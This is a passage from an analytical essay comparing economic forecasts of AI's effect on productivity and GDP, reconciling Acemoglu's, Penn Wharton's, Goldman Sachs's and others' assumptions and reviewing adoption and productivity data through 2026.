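Two other international organisations have modelled the effects across countries. In a 2025 IMF working paper, Cerutti and colleagues used a multi-sector model of the world economy that accounts for each country's exposure to AI, preparedness for it and access to it. They found that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* simulated higher productivity and lower trade costs, and projected that AI would raise world GDP by 12% to 13% and world trade by 34% to 37% by 2040. This would add about 0.8pp a year to GDP growth over fifteen years. The OECD model leaves out reductions in trade costs, such as those from better translation, because there is too little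 evidence on their size.

### Penn Wharton's adoption curve

Arnon keeps Acemoglu's formula and multiplies the result by an adoption rate that rises over time. With his inputs for current AI, and Acemoglu's labour share of 53.5%, the gain after full adoption is

40% of labour income exposed × 23% of that automated × 25% labour cost saving × 53.5% labour share ≈ 1.2%

Yet Arnon projects gains of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. These gains depend on his assumption that the inputs will improve. The share of GDP that AI affects grows from just under 10% today (40% × 23%) to around 15% over two decades, because exposed sectors grow faster than others and more tasks become profitable to automate. The labour cost saving rises from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. The formula then gives 15% × 40% × 53.5%, or about 3.2%.

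That is close to his projection of nearly 3% for 2055. The further increase to 3.7% comes almost entirely from a shift between sectors. The sectors that gain most from AI already had faster TFP growth, so as their share of the economy grows, they raise its overall growth rate by a little under 0.04pp a year, which adds about 0.7% over twenty years. This is the opposite of a Baumol effect, in which the fast-growing sectors shrink as a share of spending. The OECD economists and Arnon therefore disagree about which way AI will shift the economy, though in both cases the effect on growth over the next ten years is small.

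He based the timing on the combined adoption histories of the personal computer, the internet, cloud computing and the smartphone. Each had reached 40% to 50% of workers about ten years after its first mass-market product, and adoption then slowed. On this curve, AI adds 0.01pp to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09pp in 2027 and 0.18pp in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2pp in 2032 and falls to around 0.1pp by the end of the 2030s.

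The 25% saving has weaker support than the precision of these figures suggests. Arnon averages seven studies of AI at work, but two of them do not measure savings. In one, AI interviewers led to 17% more job starts. In the other, AI help with writing a CV made job applicants 8% more likely to be hired, though they may only have won jobs that someone else would have got.

His GDP figure may also be too low for his TFP figure. He gives 1.5% for both in 2035, which leaves out any extra investment. With that investment included and a labour share of 60%, GDP would end up 2.5% higher, though perhaps not until well after 2035.

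### Two readings of the same scores

Arnon's exposure figure of 40% is twice Acemoglu's, even though both start from the same scores. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do. They gave the categories evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 to make comparison with other measures easier. Acemoglu treated the scores as percentages, while Arnon used the category definitions instead.

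| How much of the task AI can do | Original score | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less than 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All of it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row matters most. Both economists meant to count tasks where AI can do more than half of the work. Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean exactly half and excluded every task with that score, so his 20% covers only tasks where AI can do at least 90% of the work.

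Arnon seems to be right about what the categories mean. Using the original scores directly as weights, without a cutoff, also gives 38%. Acemoglu takes his cost savings from experiments in which people worked alongside AI on tasks it could only partly do, so leaving such tasks out of the exposed share would be odd. He could still defend a strict cutoff on the grounds that a person has to finish those tasks and check the result. With 40% exposure and his other inputs unchanged, his estimate would double to about 1.3%.

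Even that may be slightly high, because the formula applies the same 23% to all tasks, and those that AI can only partly do are probably less profitable to automate. Widening the definition further makes less difference. If Arnon also counts tasks that AI can do less than half of, exposure rises to 48% and the TFP gain in 2075 rises from 3.7% to 4.4%.

Arnon says his projection leaves out changes in product quality, which AI could improve or worsen; new products and new kinds of work; and any effect on innovation. The effect on innovation could be the largest of these, and he notes that it might be positive or negative. His group's very preliminary estimate is that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035.

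The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, assumes in its 2026 projections that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Over ten years that comes to about 1%, more than Acemoglu's 0.66% and less than Arnon's 1.5%.

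## Why the figures differ, and what the evidence shows

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Some are for TFP and others for labour productivity. The table below compares the best-known estimates on a single scale, the gain in output per worker. The forecasters did not make these conversions, which divide TFP gains by a labour share of 60%, treat a gain in GDP as an equal gain in output per worker, and compound annual rates over ten years. One row comes from *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024), which uses larger inputs in Acemoglu's formula.

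| Estimate | Region | Period | Gain, pp a year | Level effect after ten years | Multiple of Acemoglu's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | 2024–2034 | 0.11 | 1.1% | 1 |
| Arnon | US | 2025–2035 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| McKinsey, generative AI alone | World | 2023–2040 | 0.1–0.6 | 1.0–6.2% | 0.9–5.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Italy, Japan | Ten years to 2034 | 0.2–0.8 | 2.0–8.3% | 1.8–7.5 |
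| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | US | Next ten years | 0.4–0.9 | 4.1–9.4% | 3.7–8.5 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | US, UK | Ten years to 2034 | 0.4–1.3 | 4.1–13.8% | 3.7–13 |
| Goldman Sachs, dated estimate | US | To 2034 | 0.6 | 6.1% | 5.5 |
| Goldman Sachs, world GDP | World | Ten years, undated | 0.7 | 7% | 6.4 |
| World Trade Organization | World | To 2040 | 0.8 | 8% | 7 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | – | Next ten years | 1.1 | 11% | 10 |
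| Goldman Sachs, full adoption | US | Ten years after about half of firms adopt | 1.5 | 15% | 14 |

Only the bottom of McKinsey's range is below Acemoglu's figure. Goldman's 15% is the largest estimate, and the only one whose ten-year period has probably not started yet.

### Where the factor of 14 comes from

Acemoglu expects AI to affect 4.6% of tasks, while Briggs and Kodnani expect it to automate 25%, a difference of a factor of 5.4. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the gain per task, since each 1% of tasks raises output per worker by about 0.24% in Acemoglu's estimate and by 0.6% in Briggs and Kodnani's. Savings of 36% on each task, instead of Acemoglu's 27%, would account for a factor of 1.3. The other factor of 1.9 has to come from what people do with the time that AI frees, in their old jobs or in new ones.

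In *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), Briggs breaks down the gap between Goldman Sachs's estimate of TFP gains, 9.2%, and Acemoglu's, 0.53%. He attributes 4.3 percentage points of the 8.7-point gap to Acemoglu's assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks will be worth automating within ten years. Another 2.4 come from new tasks and from displaced workers finding other jobs, 1.7 from larger savings and higher output among workers who stay, and only 0.3 from wider exposure. The shares depend on the order in which one changes the assumptions, so he averaged two orderings.

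A single assumption therefore accounts for half of the gap, and Briggs concedes more on it than on any other. He writes that automating many exposed tasks is not cost-effective today and may not become so within ten years. But he argues that, in the longer run, new technologies usually get cheaper, AI applications should cost little to run once built, and full automation of the exposed tasks would save several thousand dollars per worker each year. Acemoglu told Nathan that the forecasts differ more about timing than about the technology's ultimate promise.

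The gap is smaller when both forecasts end in 2034. Briggs estimates a GDP gain of 6.1% by then, compared with Acemoglu's 0.9%, which includes the reduction for hard tasks. The 6.1% is larger than the roughly 2% implied by the bank's published growth forecasts because Briggs excludes two offsets: some AI spending replaces investment in other technology, and he thinks productivity growth would have slowed without AI. The second adjustment relies on a guess about how productivity would have grown without AI, which nobody can observe. The report's introduction presents the 9% productivity gain as a forecast for the next decade, although it applies only after full adoption.

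Acemoglu defends his low inputs in the interview. One study found that programmers worked 56% faster with AI, but he left it out because their task was unusually simple, and he doubts that such savings extend to open-ended work. He also doubts that more data and computing power will improve AI as fast as the industry expects. He says that training a model on twice as much Reddit text may make it better at casual conversation without helping a customer-service worker fix someone's video connection.

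### One formula, many answers

The MIT Stone Center's comparison shows that Aghion and Bunel got ten times Acemoglu's result because they multiplied four inputs that were each higher than his. Their exposed share is three times his, their profitable share 2.2 times, their cost saving 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times.

In a later article, *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel use published studies of the inputs to estimate that AI could add 0.07pp to 1.24pp a year to productivity growth, with a median of 0.68pp. The bottom of the range matches Acemoglu's estimate. They consider the median a lower bound because the formula leaves out any help AI gives in producing new ideas.

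Their other method uses historical comparisons instead of the formula. AI would add 1.3pp a year if its effect matched that of electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8pp if it matched that of computers in the US around 2000. This method has the same weakness as Goldman's historical argument, because it compares AI only with technologies that turned out to be important.

Two more years of evidence have not narrowed the range. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three paths for the US to 2030, starting from measurements of AI use in mid-2026.

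| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain about four years early. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by more than the roughly 5% that the usual conversion from TFP would give, because automation makes firms want more capital and the capital stock ends up 13.8% larger. The conversions in the first table are therefore too low if AI mostly replaces workers.

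Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the median answers gave results close to the substantial scenario. However, about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it. The three paths begin at the same point and barely separate before 2028, so the economic data to date cannot show which one the US is on.

### How much work AI can do, and at what cost

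Most of the exposure figures are based on what people thought the models of 2023 could do. The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much has changed since then. It measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That same month, the research group Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. They tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

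These results make Acemoglu's 20% for exposure look too low, especially as it counts only tasks of which AI can do at least 90%. They bear less on his 23% for profitable use, which was the larger source of disagreement with Goldman. Neil Thompson, whose research group produced the study behind that figure, told Goldman Sachs in June 2026 that besides being capable of a task, an AI system needs access to the right information, such as a patient's private records, and has to cost less than it saves. He expects adoption to take much longer than the improvement in capability. In the same programme, Acemoglu said that most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications, except in software engineering.

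Korinek and colleagues make a rough estimate that AI affected 14% of US tasks by mid-2026, based on what people use Anthropic's Claude for at work. They also estimate that workers used AI about 10% of the times they performed those tasks. Multiplying the two suggests that AI was used in 1.4% of all work, nearly a third of the 4.6% that Acemoglu expects by 2034. The 10% is partly a judgement, so this is weak evidence that his figure is too low.

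The saving per task is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues start from productivity gains of 35% to 57%, in line with field trials. An earlier analysis of conversations with Claude implied that people finished tasks about five times as fast. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic got 0.7pp to 1.8pp a year from usage data and a framework like Acemoglu's, and the difference in savings per task probably helps to explain that result. Time saved in a chat differs from time saved on the job, where someone still has to check the answer and use it.

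The economists Jones and Tonetti challenge the idea of a fixed saving. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it for the same cost as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people, historically by at least 5 percentage points a year. At that pace, a task automated at the start of a decade costs 39% less by the end, and one automated halfway through costs 22% less. Acemoglu's 27% is between the two, but it would be too low if AI improved faster than earlier machines, which seems likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year.

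### What displaced workers do next

Briggs argues that displaced workers will find productive new jobs, citing the last eighty years, when new occupations accounted for about 85% of US job growth. Acemoglu replies that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction, and that creation has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, especially for workers without a college degree. The history fits both views, since research cited by Korinek and colleagues found that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but replaced only about half of them from 1987 to 2017.

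Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to March 2026, describes early evidence on new tasks from a Danish study of 25,000 workers in eleven occupations where AI is useful. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, rising to 17% in firms that encouraged AI use. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, however, the study found no change in earnings or hours, and ruled out effects larger than 2%.

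In the US, Briggs estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 a month, mainly in fields such as technology, consulting and graphic design. By October the effect seemed to be spreading. *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employment grew more slowly, and unemployment was higher, in non-manufacturing industries where more firms used AI. This is only a correlation, and it does not show whether the people affected found other work. Acemoglu does not foresee mass unemployment either, and expects net job losses of less than 2% to 4% within five years.

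### How fast firms adopt

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. According to Korinek and colleagues, the US Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. The OECD (2026) cites an employment-weighted figure of about 78% for November 2025. Much of the gap is due to different definitions of AI use.

Even the 18% is not far below the 23% that Filippucci and colleagues assumed for the tenth year of their slowest scenario, so the number of adopters is ahead of that forecast. But the amount of work they do with AI is far behind it, because the formula is based on firms using AI for every exposed task, and few come close. Imas describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three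 years, and the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Carollo and colleagues also find that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Many forecasters expect this lag to continue. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but GDP growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in a typical official or private forecast. Economists told the Forecasting Research Institute that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build and that businesses need time to integrate new tools.

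### Whether AI speeds up innovation

Acemoglu's formula and most of the others leave out faster innovation. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) focus on it in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. They divide the economy into an upstream sector that produces commercial knowledge, such as software, research and designs, and a downstream sector that uses it. AI makes the upstream sector more productive, which adds to overall productivity in proportion to that sector's size. It also gives downstream firms more and better software.

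They expect the effect to arrive faster than with earlier technologies because the upstream sector is already large. Software makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies. Steam engine production took around a hundred years to reach that share. Their central estimate is that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth and about 0.3 points to Europe's. Over ten years, the US figure compounds to 10.5%, between nine and ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

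They also argue that AI's effect is already visible in the data. Annual growth in US nonfarm labour productivity rose from 0.8% in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024, and software accounted for half of the increase. However, this calculation covers all software, including payroll systems and phone apps, and most of the period came before ChatGPT, so half of the increase is better read as an upper limit on AI's contribution.

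Korinek and colleagues, by contrast, find that faster research has almost no effect by 2030. It raises their measure of the stock of ideas by 0.07% in the modest scenario and 0.61% in the extreme one. In their model, research still depends on physical work, and ideas accumulate slowly. They leave out the possibility that AI speeds up the development of better AI, and call their result a likely lower bound. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Bontadini and colleagues estimate a long-run effect and count marketing, design and business software as innovation.

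Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research. They cite its use in studying proteins and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Acemoglu's forecast that AI was unlikely to transform science within ten years looks too cautious about discovery, but it could still be right about GDP in 2034, because companies often need many years to turn a discovery into a product.

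### Productivity so far, and the money going into data centres

US output per hour has grown faster in recent years, but the figures for 2025 vary. The OECD gives 1.7% for the whole economy, down from 2.2% in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 2.2% for private business outside farming. In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated 2.7%, after the Bureau cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while output kept growing at a healthy pace.

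Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that Brynjolfsson sees this as the start of a "harvest phase". In his view, firms that adopt a major new technology first spend years on training and reorganisation, which official statistics mostly miss, so measured productivity dips before it rises. He added that confirming the trend would take several more periods of growth. Jason Furman, an economist who had doubted that AI was affecting the aggregate figures, came to share Brynjolfsson's view in March 2026, and so did Imas.

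The best reason for doubt is that the Bureau's figures show TFP growing more slowly in 2025 than its average rate since 2019. If AI were helping firms to produce more with the same workers and equipment, TFP growth should have risen. Brynjolfsson's point about unmeasured spending could explain why it did not, but it could also be used to explain away almost any disappointing figure for several years.

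Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. The OECD refers to "early, tentative signals" and lists other possible causes, including the shift to digital work during the pandemic. In any case, an effect as small as the one Acemoglu estimates would not be visible in productivity figures that move by half a point from one year to the next.

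Surveys of firms and workers suggest larger gains. Imas describes a survey of nearly 750 US finance chiefs in which AI raised revenue per worker by about 0.4% to 0.8% in 2025, depending on the industry, though firms may have taken some of that revenue from competitors. Using workers' estimates of the time AI saved them, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculated that it may have raised US productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared, already more than Acemoglu's estimate for ten years. But people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

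Investment can raise GDP without any of these gains. Building a data centre adds to GDP, minus the value of imported chips and equipment, even if nobody finds a profitable use for it. Rising share prices also increase spending. Lichtenberg reports Goldman's estimate that the AI stock boom raised US consumer spending over the past year by an amount equal to 0.25% of GDP. The productivity forecasts don't include this demand, only what the new capital later helps to produce.

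In October 2026 Hatzius expected the AI boom's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. AI investment was still rising quickly, but its contribution to growth depends on how much it increases each year, and he expected the increases to slow. He expected the investment to pay off eventually in higher productivity and profits. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was less sure. He found that inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was rising at the seven largest technology companies but flat across the rest of the S&P 500, and he saw no sign of AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP. If Hatzius is right about the timing, US growth could slow in 2027 just as the productivity gains in Goldman's forecast are due to begin.
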